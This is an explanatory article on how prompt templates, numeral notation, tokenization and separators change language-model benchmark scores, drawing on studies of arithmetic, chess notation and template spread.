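# How Prompt Format and Notation Affect Tests of Language Model Capabilities

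## What a test score measures and where format enters

A large language model is a program that continues text, and much of what developers, regulators and users believe about these programs comes from tests. A typical test, or benchmark, is a set of questions with known answers. An evaluator gives the model each question, or *item*, in a written prompt, compares the reply with the correct answer, and reports the share of matches as a score. The evaluator also chooses the prompt's format, such as which symbols to write the question in, how to label the answer options, and what to put before and after the question. These choices have little to do with the questions themselves, but they can change the score. A model may solve a problem in one format and miss the same problem in another, so someone who sees only one result can draw the wrong conclusion about what the model can do.

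### How a prompt reaches the model

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Tokens can include spaces, so small changes in typography change the input. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an encoding can represent "red", "Red" and "red" with a leading space as different tokens, and different models can split the same text differently.

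From the list of tokens the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat this function as the model proper and everything around it as background conditions. A further step, usually the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

```
P(v | x) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)
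```

Here x is the list of tokens so far, z_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the temperature T sets how strongly the highest-scoring tokens dominate. The software picks a token, adds it to the list and repeats the calculation. This procedure never separates the content of a problem from its presentation. Prompts that present the same problem differently are different lists of tokens. Training may bring the resulting answers close together, but the formula does not guarantee that they agree.

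Chat assistants work in the same way. Their developers train them further on conversations in which special control tokens mark who is speaking, and a *chat template* puts those markers around each new message. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from the open-model distributor Hugging Face, compares Mistral-7B-Instruct with Zephyr-7B. Both descend from the same base model but use different markers, and according to the page, they would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the assistant's reply is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

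Inside the chat template sits the evaluator's own *prompt template*, the fixed text, labels, separators and layout into which each item goes. Many evaluators also include *few-shot examples*, solved items that come before the one to be answered. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, write the whole construction as a formula:

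```
instruction + p(D1) + p(D2) + ... + p(Dn) + p(Dn+1)
```

The template p formats each example, D1 to Dn, and then the new item Dn+1, whose answer field stays empty for the model to fill. With five examples, a change to a colon in the template therefore appears at least six times in the prompt.

The software that usually does this assembly is called a *harness*. It presents items to a model, manages the model's context and tools, and collects its answers. A harness's default settings are also format choices. In the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, turning on the chat template also turns the few-shot examples into earlier turns of a conversation and removes the space that otherwise separates question from answer, according to its documentation page *Chat Templates*. An evaluator who compares scores with the template on and off therefore changes at least three things at once.

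### Capability, performance and the demands of a test

Researchers report benchmark scores as evidence of something broader than the score itself. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and split each into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Social scientists call the phenomenon a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot measure a construct directly the way they can measure a person's height.

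A model's *performance* is what it did in one test under one set of conditions, while its *capability* is what it can do when asked in some reasonable way. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated performance from competence in the 1960s. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence without reference to human knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

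"Reasonable" is a necessary restriction. Harding and Sharadin suggest that practitioners commonly credit a model with an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, and they show that this is too generous. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. They therefore require that the output be best explained by its being directed at the task. As a behavioural check, they propose that the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when "+" becomes "plus".

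Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards an answer that flips when only a separator changes, because the answer fails the second half of their check. The answer then counts neither for nor against the model, which prevents evaluators from concluding that a model lacks an ability because of one bad layout. But if most answers are discarded, little evidence remains, so they warn against ability claims that rest on a narrow range of surviving items.

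A model's performance on a test can fall short of its capability because the test also requires things other than the ability of interest, such as counting or following an answer layout. These extra requirements are called *auxiliary demands*. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish them from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into word problems or pictures changes the demands, even if the arithmetic is no harder.

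They compared pairs of methods that test the same ability but place different demands on the model. To test word prediction, for instance, they measured the probability a model gives to the last word of a passage, both directly and after an explicit question about which word is most likely to come next. The question adds a demand because the model must also interpret it. Across four domains, the more demanding method produced lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. They tested open models of the Llama-2 generation, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current systems, but the reasoning about what a test requires does not depend on the generation.

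An auxiliary demand is one source of a *confound*, a factor other than the tested ability that affects the score. Confounds also arise when the conditions of an experiment differ in more than the factor being studied. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a cultural comparison with one prompt in Chinese and the other in English. If the answers differ, the cause may be the cultural identity being studied or the language of the prompt.

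### One problem in several forms

Consider an invented item:

```
Question: A train leaves at 14:35. The journey takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive?
A. 15:15
B. 15:25
C. 15:35
D. 16:25
Answer:
```

The correct option is B. An evaluator could change the option labels:

```
Question: A train leaves at 14:35. The journey takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive?
I. 15:15
II. 15:25
III. 15:35
IV. 16:25
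Answer:
```

Or the separator, with double bars in place of line breaks:

```
Question: A train leaves at 14:35. The journey takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive? || A. 15:15 || B. 15:25 || C. 15:35 || D. 16:25 || Answer:
```

Or the *notation*, the symbols in which the content of the problem is written:

```
Question: A train leaves at 2:35 p.m. The journey takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive?
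A. 3:15 p.m.
B. 3:25 p.m.
C. 3:35 p.m.
D. 4:25 p.m.
Answer:
```

Labels, separators and clock conventions are *surface features* of this item because they can change without changing the problem or its correct answer. The most useful test of whether a change affects only format is whether a competent solver, told any new conventions, would face the same problem. All three variants pass this test. Suppose the evaluator writes every time as minutes after midnight, so that the train leaves at 875 and the options run from 915 to 985. The facts are the same and the correct option is still B, but the solver now adds 50 to 875 and never has to carry past the hour. This removes the part of the task that took some skill, so a higher score would not be evidence of sensitivity to format.

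Sclar and colleagues use a stricter, mechanical definition of equivalent formats. Their grammar of formats keeps the wording of every label, such as "Question", and varies only capitals, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. They define *spread* as the highest score minus the lowest across a set of equivalent formats, and the largest they found was 76 percentage points. The narrow definition of equivalence leaves almost no room for argument, but it excludes rewording and changes of notation, for which someone has to judge whether two formats are equivalent.

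Such judgements can be hard. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) discuss converting Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture puzzle from intelligence testing, into grids of digits that stand for each shape's type, size and colour. They write that the digits "(arguably)" preserve the relational demands of the original. The hedge is fair because a solver who receives the attributes as separate digits no longer has to pick them out of a picture.

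### Where format can change the outcome

Format can affect a test score at four points: when the model reads the problem, when it works the problem out, when it writes the answer, and when the evaluator scores the answer.

Format can first affect a score when the model reads the problem. "14:35" and "2:35 p.m." become different tokens, and training may have made one notation more familiar to the model than the other. If a notation is unusual, the evaluator can put a *comprehension check* before the real problem, a simple question such as which of two times is later. The surrounding text matters too. A heading like "Trick questions" above the train item would be a *context cue*, text that suggests what kind of task this is or what kind of answer is expected. Because a language model continues text, it may give an answer that fits the heading.

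Format can limit how much computation a model does before it answers. Each version of the train item ends in "Answer:", and if the evaluator looks only at the next token, the model has no room for intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results that models built on the Transformer, the standard architecture, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass but can compute more by writing out steps. They also describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times. Given the same sentence about glow sticks in mason jars, where someone "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big", it preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. Present-day reasoning models generate hidden tokens before they reply, so the number of hidden tokens they are allowed matters more than the last word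 of the template.

Notation can add work at this stage too. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?". Models did well on these, but worse when other researchers rearranged the alphabet. Those researchers inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original team replied that the rearranged puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar order, which the models did badly without a tool. A person who has the new alphabet on the page faces the same analogy, so the change passes the test of equivalence, but it may still add more work for a model than for the person.

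A model that has worked out 15:25 may still write "15:25" when the expected answer is "B", or put the letter inside a paragraph of explanation. Some benchmarks make answering in the required format harder. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require structured output such as JSON, a data format with strict punctuation, for at least some items.

Of the same benchmarks, 81.3% use exact matching in their scoring and 40.7% use no other metric, so the results depend heavily on *answer extraction*, the rule or program that finds the final answer in the model's text. In *log-likelihood scoring*, the evaluator instead reads no generated text and takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability. An *LLM judge* is a second language model that decides whether the answer is correct. A scoring rule can produce an apparent change of ability by itself. Harding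 and Sharadin point to a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two versions because the scoring mishandled a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

### Two ways to misread a score

Format can make a test score misleadingly low or high. The psychologist Messick described both errors in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He called the first construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when poor readers who know their history score badly on an exam written in dense prose, and the second construct-irrelevant easiness, as when clues in the format of the questions give the answers away. He treated validity as a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test, so a score of 60% can support one claim about a model but not another.

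An evaluator can mistake a format failure for inability. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption behind this mistake auxiliary oversight. One of their examples is a study of deeply nested sentences, which found that people matched subjects with verbs better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. When another researcher added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The original scores were accurate, but it was wrong to infer from them that the models lacked the capability.

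The opposite error is to mistake success under one favourable or leading format for general ability. The instruction to output 57 is a crude example. A subtler one would be a version of the train test in which B is the correct option in most items, so that a model that tends to choose B does well whether or not it understands the timetable. Harding and Sharadin cite real cases, including BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of logical inference. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped on items designed to make those shortcuts fail.

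Millière and Rathkopf hold that language model researchers guard against this second error far more than against the first. The two errors do call for different evidence. Reliable success on fresh items, in a format that does not hint at the answers, is enough to show that a model can do a task. Failure in three or four formats is not enough to show that it cannot, because an untried prompt may work better, and the search for better prompts, known as *elicitation*, has no obvious end.

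It is also not always clear which demands are auxiliary. Messick, who called the question "tricky and contentious," pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of what a broader test of mathematical power should cover. Similarly, with format, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can add 50 minutes to 14:35 should not count a missing bracket in its JSON as an error, but a railway company whose software will read that JSON has good reason to.

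## Choose the notation in which the problem is written

An evaluator first chooses the notation of the problem. The same sum can be written with or without commas grouping its digits, and in ordinary digits, Kannada numerals or invented symbols. The correct answer stays the same, but the score can change because the notation affects how the tokenizer splits the problem and how common the symbols were in the training data.

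### How tokenizers split numbers

Most tokenizers come from byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This splits numbers haphazardly. For example, GPT-3's tokenizer has a single token for some three-digit numbers but not for others (Singh and Strouse, *Tokenization counts*, 2024). Developers later set rules for splitting numbers. The first two generations of Llama models gave every digit its own token, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every number of one, two or three digits and cut longer numbers into groups of three from the left. Both rules remain in use. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models use tokens of up to three digits (*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language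 Models*, 2026).

Grouping from the left causes trouble in addition, where digits line up from the right. Singh and Strouse illustrate this with one sum, shown here with bars between the number tokens:

```
Without commas:  830|208|0  +  352|945|6  =  118|315|36
With commas:     8|,|302|,|080  +  3|,|529|,|456  =  11|,|831|,|536
```

Without commas, the addends start with the tokens 830 and 352. Their sum is 1182, or 1183 with the carry from 208 + 945. The first token of the answer holds only three digits, so the model has to write 118 and start the next token with the 3. With commas, each number token in the answer is the sum of one token from each addend: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536.

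Singh and Strouse gave the models 90 sums with addends of seven to nine digits, each after eight solved examples. Writing the numbers with commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. To test whether familiarity with the comma format explained the gain, Singh and Strouse also tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs as separators. GPT-3.5 did about as well with 8#302#080 as with commas. To test whether the extra tokens helped by giving the model more computation, they tried separators that kept the digits grouped from the left and, in another version, extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change restored the higher accuracy.

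GPT-3.5's mistakes also suggest that misaligned tokens were the problem. On a larger set of sums, it did about equally well with and without commas when the answer had as many digits as one of the addends. When the answer was longer than both, as in the example, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, where the second token begins, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

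The effect was weaker in a later version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but any model that splits numbers into tokens starting from the left can have the same misalignment.

These main tests changed the grouping in the question and the answer together. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) varied the two separately in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. They trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition, with either single digits or whole numbers as tokens in the question and, independently, in the answer. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably however the question was split, while models that wrote the whole answer as one token learned less reliably. Baeumel et al. argue that a model writing three tokens can work out one digit at a time,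 whereas a model producing 578 as one token must work out all three digits in a single pass, and training penalises any error without indicating which digit was wrong.

The evidence for the answer side is less clear among the best-trained models. Baeumel and colleagues report the accuracy of the five best checkpoints (saved versions) of each kind of model. Those with digits in the question and whole numbers in the answer reached 98.9%, and those with the reverse arrangement reached 98.6%. Only the models with whole numbers in both fell far behind, at 85.3%. Singh and Strouse also found that GPT-3.5 improved much more when the question was rewritten with commas than when only the answer used them. How the question is split therefore seems to matter too, at least for some models.

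There is no agreement on which rule is better. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens improved arithmetic. But of the large models that Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on sums with formatted numbers, and it was the only one they identified as splitting numbers into single digits. They do not attribute this to tokenization alone, since the models differ in many other ways. A model's default way of splitting text may also not be the best one for it. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better on several tasks, including addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers, when the text was not split in the usual way.

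Few researchers report how their models split numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how numbers were split, and 83 compared models that split them differently without noting the difference.

### How familiar the notation is

Reddy and colleagues also tested how much familiarity matters by writing 336 arithmetic problems in 20 numeral scripts besides the ordinary digits 0 to 9. In samples from four large collections of training text, ordinary digits made up 72.4% of all digits, the Perso-Arabic script 12.2% and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, 9.1%. No other script exceeded 1.4%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B fell by roughly 66 to 87% on average when the problems were not in ordinary digits.

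The models could read most of these scripts. When asked only to translate a number into ordinary digits, their average accuracy ranged from 77% for Llama to 92% for Claude, and all four translated every Kannada number correctly. Yet Kannada digits reduced the odds of a correct answer to an arithmetic problem by a factor of about 7.5 in a statistical model that excluded Gemini because its scores were so low.

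Recognising digits was therefore not enough. The prompt also told the models to give only the answer, in the same script as the question, so they could not write the sum in ordinary digits first and translate the result back. The low scores show that the models often failed to do the whole task without writing out the steps. They are much weaker evidence about whether the models could calculate with Kannada numerals if allowed to show their working. A list matching each symbol to an ordinary digit helped most, while naming the script in the prompt did not help noticeably.

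A script's frequency only loosely predicts the size of its penalty. Devanagari digits are about 45 times as common as Kannada digits in the sampled text, but their estimated penalties were almost the same. Tokenization explains part of the difference between scripts, since each extra token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. Some scripts also changed how the number was structured. The Chinese version of 3,826,995 was 三百八十二万六千九百九十五, which reads roughly as "382 ten-thousands, 6 thousands, 9 hundreds, 9 tens and 5". The model has to convert this into place values or calculate in a different system, and Chinese had the largest penalty of the scripts analyzed.

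Reddy and colleagues then kept ordinary digits and changed only the punctuation. Scores were lowest with the format common in continental Europe and Latin America, which turns 922,436.38 into 922.436,38. The Swiss format, 922'436,38, lowered scores less, even though it was only about a third as common in the sampled text. Reddy and colleagues suggest this is because models often see groups of digits separated by full stops in internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. The full stop is also ambiguous, since "4.359" can mean a little more than four or more than four thousand. A familiar symbol with a competing meaning can therefore be worse than a rare one. Two solved examples in the same format raised accuracy by 20 to 60%, which suggests that the format, not the arithmetic, caused many of the failures.

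Familiar notation can also make a score too high. Shih, Lin and Hsieh (2025), in *Reasoning Over the Glyphs*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. All three models solved a puzzle in Malayalam, a major language of southern India, almost perfectly when it used real Malayalam characters, but performance generally dropped when numbered placeholders replaced them. Gemini's answers to the original version used the term "direct object", although the puzzle called it something else, so the model may have drawn on knowledge of Malayalam grammar from training.

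The placeholders removed that knowledge but also gave the models more to keep track of. The drop could mean the first score was too high, the second was too low, or both. Claude did almost perfectly again when it had a picture showing which character each placeholder stood for, but this result fits either explanation. On a puzzle in Meroitic, an ancient script with little training data, the models did poorly even with the real characters. Shih and colleagues used only five puzzles and mostly describe the answers in words, so their results illustrate the problem but don't measure its size.

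### Arithmetic in replaced symbols

An evaluator can use invented symbols to make a familiar problem look unfamiliar. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) took five additions with numbers of three to five digits and replaced every digit and operator with a new symbol. Each prompt began with a table giving the meaning of every symbol, so the model had to translate the sum and then add. The sums stayed the same while the symbols became more meaningful, from nonsense strings such as "ahxa" to unrelated words, then words that formed a statement, and finally words that formed a request.

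In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign. With the other substitutions, the sum 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". A model could give 40896, write that number in the new symbols, or answer "Paris". Each model received each sum ten times per level, and the table gives the percentage of responses with the correct sum.

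| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense strings | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

New symbols alone did little harm, since all four models added nonsense strings almost without error when given a complete table of meanings. GPT-4o's accuracy fell when the symbols formed meaningful sentences, even though it always tried to do the sum instead of answering the question in the sentence. An evaluator who had used only ordinary words as symbols could not have separated the effect of translating the symbols from the interference of the words' usual meanings.

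The results do not support De Leeuw and colleagues' broad conclusion that language models do not genuinely reason, since the reasoning model o1 was perfect at four levels and got 94% at the fifth. They also suggest that writing out reasoning may strengthen the distraction, because r1, which does this by design, did worse than v3. Among the OpenAI models, however, the reasoning model did much better. r1's scores also match GPT-4o's exactly at four of the five levels, an unlikely coincidence and a reason to check that column before relying on it. The phrase "answer in one word", used as symbols at the last level, is also a real instruction, so that level partly tests which instruction the model follows.

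### Chess from a game record

Chess has a notation that appears in large quantities online. A standard game record, in a format known as PGN, lists the moves in order:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

A model that continues this text is choosing White's third move. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight reported that most language models played chess terribly, with one exception, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises the follow-up. The exception was a completion model, which continues the text it receives, while the others from OpenAI were chat models. Dynomight theorised that turning the game record into a conversation made the moves much worse.

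The first comparison could not establish this, because the models differed in their training as well as their format. Dynomight then changed the prompt for a single chat model, GPT-4o. The two changes that helped most were adding three examples of inputs with valid moves and telling the model to repeat all the moves so far before adding the next. With such prompts, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Its earlier results therefore greatly understated how well it could play without further training.

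Repeating the moves could help because it puts the familiar game record back directly before the answer, or because it gives the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it chooses a move. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. Willison points to the training data, since OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's training data included game records from players rated 1800 or higher on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. Plausibly, then, the notation gave access to something the model had learned, although the disclosure was about GPT-4 and not the model that played best from the start.

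A trailing space can also interfere with how a model continues a game record. The next move after "3." normally begins with a token that includes the space before it. If the prompt already ends in a space, the model has to continue with a move that lacks one, a sequence it will rarely have seen in training. The cause is easy to miss because the prompts with and without the trailing space look almost identical.

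A description of a chess board, such as a diagram or a list of pieces, shows where the pieces are, while a player given a game record must work this out before choosing a move. The description may also leave out earlier moves that determine whether a player can still castle. If a model does better with the description, the reason may be that it doesn't have to follow the game, rather than that the notation is more familiar.

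### When a new notation makes a new problem

Replacing the plus sign with an unfamiliar symbol passes the equivalence test from the previous section if the prompt explains the symbol, because a competent solver still faces the same problem. If "4 α 5" means "4 + 5", the answer is still 9. Giving the plus sign a new meaning fails the test because it changes the problem. If "a + b" means 2a + 3b, then "4 + 5" equals 23, and the solver must also multiply.

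Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) deliberately used changes of the second type in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. They had found signs that models had seen GSM8K's word problems during training, so they built GSM8k+, a version in which each item gives new meanings to +, −, × and /. The story and the order of the steps stay the same, but a memorised answer is now wrong. This helps counter memorisation. However, a lower score on GSM8k+ than on GSM8K is not a notation effect, because the arithmetic and the correct answers have changed.

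It is harder to classify changes that make hidden information visible. Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, studied puzzles about number words. Languages usually leave the arithmetic in such words unstated, as English does when "twenty-three" means 20 + 3. They took ten puzzles in different languages, replaced the number words with letters or made-up words, and wrote each puzzle in several ways:

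```
No operator:            A B
Familiar operator:      A + B
Unfamiliar symbol:      A α B
Unfamiliar word:        A xebrut B
```

The models, o1-mini and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, each attempted every puzzle five times. With familiar operators, o1-mini solved essentially all of them. Unfamiliar symbols did not reliably improve results by as much. When made-up words stood for both numbers and operators, the models did worse on average than with no operator at all, perhaps because they could not identify which words stood for numbers.

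Bhattacharya and colleagues take this as evidence that the models cannot reliably infer the hidden structure of number words. That is a reasonable reading for those two models, but it concerns an ability rather than sensitivity to notation. With "A B", the solver has to discover that there is an operation and which one it is, whereas a plus sign shows both. With "A α B", the solver still has to work out the operation, because the prompt never explains α. To measure the effect of the symbol alone, an evaluator would have to add "α means addition" and compare the result with "A + B". De Leeuw and colleagues' table of meanings provided this kind of definition. For the same reason, a letter puzzle with a made-up alphabet has to give the new order of the letters in the prompt.

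### Setting up the test

Most tests should by default use the notation in which the problem usually appears. A test of addition, for example, should use ordinary digits, grouped in a way that suits the model. The exception is a test of an unusual notation itself. A company whose customers write prices in Kannada numerals needs to know how well a model handles them, and a good score with ordinary digits does not show this.

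An unfamiliar notation should be tested in a separate condition, with the same items and its own score, because averaging it with the default would hide the difference between them. The prompt should explain every new symbol, and the symbols should not have a competing meaning unless the evaluator wants to study that effect. Changing the notation of the question and the answer separately also helps. Reddy and colleagues' script test changed both, so its drop in score combines the difficulties of reading, calculating with and writing the numerals.

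Before running the test, the evaluator should put complete prompts and their expected answers through the model's tokenizer. The evaluator should look for numbers that split at different places in the question and the answer, a space at the end of the prompt, and characters that break into several pieces. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's tokenizer uses three tokens for the thin space that some countries put between groups of digits. Some developers do not publish their tokenizers, which limits this check. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Reddy and colleagues could report only the number of tokens. One sum took 14 tokens with Indian digit grouping and 12 in each of the other five formats.

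The last preparation is a comprehension check in which the model must use the notation, not just recognise it. Llama 3.3 identified the Myanmar script every time but translated none of its numbers correctly. If a model fails such a check, its score on the main test is weak evidence of its arithmetic ability. If it passes, as all four models did with Kannada, the notation may still interfere with the calculation. The evaluator can then let the model rewrite the problem in ordinary notation before solving it. When Singh and Strouse used solved examples to get GPT-3.5 to copy out each sum with commas first, it did nearly as well as when the problems already had commas.

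## Choose the prompt template and test alternatives

After choosing a notation, the evaluator puts each item into a prompt template. The template requires small formatting choices, such as whether a colon follows the word "Question" or whether a line break or a semicolon separates two solved examples. These choices have changed the scores of older and smaller models by tens of percentage points. The strongest recent models are much less sensitive to the template on average, although their answers to individual questions can still change with it.

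### How far equivalent templates can differ

Most later work on templates builds on the study by Sclar and colleagues, which uses a grammar to assemble templates from fields. Each field has a descriptor, such as "Passage", a separator, such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, capitalization, option numbering, the string that joins one field to the next, and any brackets around the option labels. Sclar and colleagues used values common in templates written by people and ruled out unnatural combinations.

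They applied the grammar to 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice tasks and 34 were classification tasks. For each task, they drew 10 formats at random and kept the instruction, the solved examples and their order the same. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across all models and numbers of examples. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of the LLaMA-2 models. Spreads remained substantial with larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions).

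The often-quoted maximum spread of 76 points comes from LLaMA-2-13B. Testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the spread, because an untried format may do better or worse than all ten. A search algorithm that efficiently finds the best and worst of 320 formats gave GPT-3.5 a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. For a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B, the median was 17.1 and the maximum was 87.6, higher than the often-quoted 76. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

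One of the tasks shows how small the change can be. The model had to decide whether a short passage concerned a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing two colons raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%:

```
4.3%:    passage:<text>
         answer:<text>

82.6%:   passage <text>
         answer <text>
```

Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score of 4.3% suggests that, with the colons, the model systematically favoured wrong answers rather than just becoming less certain.

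Sclar and colleagues also looked for features that make a template good or bad in general, using LLaMA-2-7B. The separator after the descriptor mattered most. In 22% of tasks, at least two separators produced clearly different ranges of accuracy, whatever the rest of the template looked like. The numbering style of the options had this effect in 10% of tasks and capitalization in none, though capitalization could still matter in combination with other features. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in sequence, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would by chance. An evaluator therefore can't expect to reach a good template by improving a poor one step by step.

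Larger layout changes also affect scores. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared the same prompts written in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. On HumanEval, a programming test, one version of GPT-4 solved 76.2% of the problems with plain text prompts and 22.0% with JSON. The paper concludes that GPT-4 is more robust than GPT-3.5, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo had a smaller gap between formats than GPT-3.5 on five of the seven tests. But when translating code from C# into Java, GPT-4 Turbo had a gap of 15 points, compared with about 9 for GPT-3.5.

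### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates solved examples. They tried 30 of them, including the line break, comma, hash sign and question mark. They tested models mainly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from history to mathematics, and also on ARC-challenge, which has science questions. The table gives accuracy in percent and spreads in percentage points for the instruction-tuned versions of four open models.

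| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | Average on MMLU | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 39.8 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 43.4 | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 49.7 | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 | 16.1 | 2.6 |

Su and colleagues summarise the effect on MMLU as "±23%", which is easy to misread because the 23.5 points for Qwen are the full difference between its scores with the best and worst characters. No character is a neutral baseline, so the natural reference is the average over all 30. Compared with that average, Qwen scored 15 points higher with the best character and 8 points lower with the worst. The spreads on ARC were much smaller, so the effect also depends heavily on the benchmark.

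GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the score with "?" was about four standard deviations below the average. Most of the other characters lowered the score far less. A question mark is also an odd separator between examples, which few evaluators would use by accident. The low scores with "&" and "#" are more worrying because people use these characters to separate or mark parts of a text.

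Part of the effect may come from the test setup. Su and colleagues put all the examples and the question into a single user message, so the separating character had to show where each example ended. If a harness presents the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, the chat template's control tokens mark those boundaries. This might well reduce the spread, but it would need to be tested separately.

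Su and colleagues added a line telling the model that it would see multiple-choice questions with answers, "separated by" the character in use. On MMLU, this raised Qwen's average over all characters from 49.7% to 63.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 39.8% to 42.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. A higher average does not by itself mean a smaller spread across characters, and some of the gain may come from telling the model what kind of questions to expect. Still, the line takes almost no effort to add, and it raised the average in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

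### Why a template changes the answer

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which may all be partly true. One concerns the model's internal representation of the prompt. Sclar and colleagues recorded the activity in the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B just before it produced its first token. They reduced these records to their 100 main directions of variation and trained a small classifier to identify which of 10 formats the prompt used. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks they analyzed, so the model's activity just before it answers clearly reflects the format.

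A model has to register a format in order to continue it, so such a trace is not harmful in itself. The evidence linking it to performance is a correlation, which does not show that the trace causes wrong answers. The spread in accuracy tended to be larger on tasks where two directions were enough to tell the formats apart, with a correlation of 0.42 for prompts with one example and 0.56 for prompts with five. Sclar and colleagues call this correlation moderate in their results but high in their discussion, and "moderate" is more accurate.

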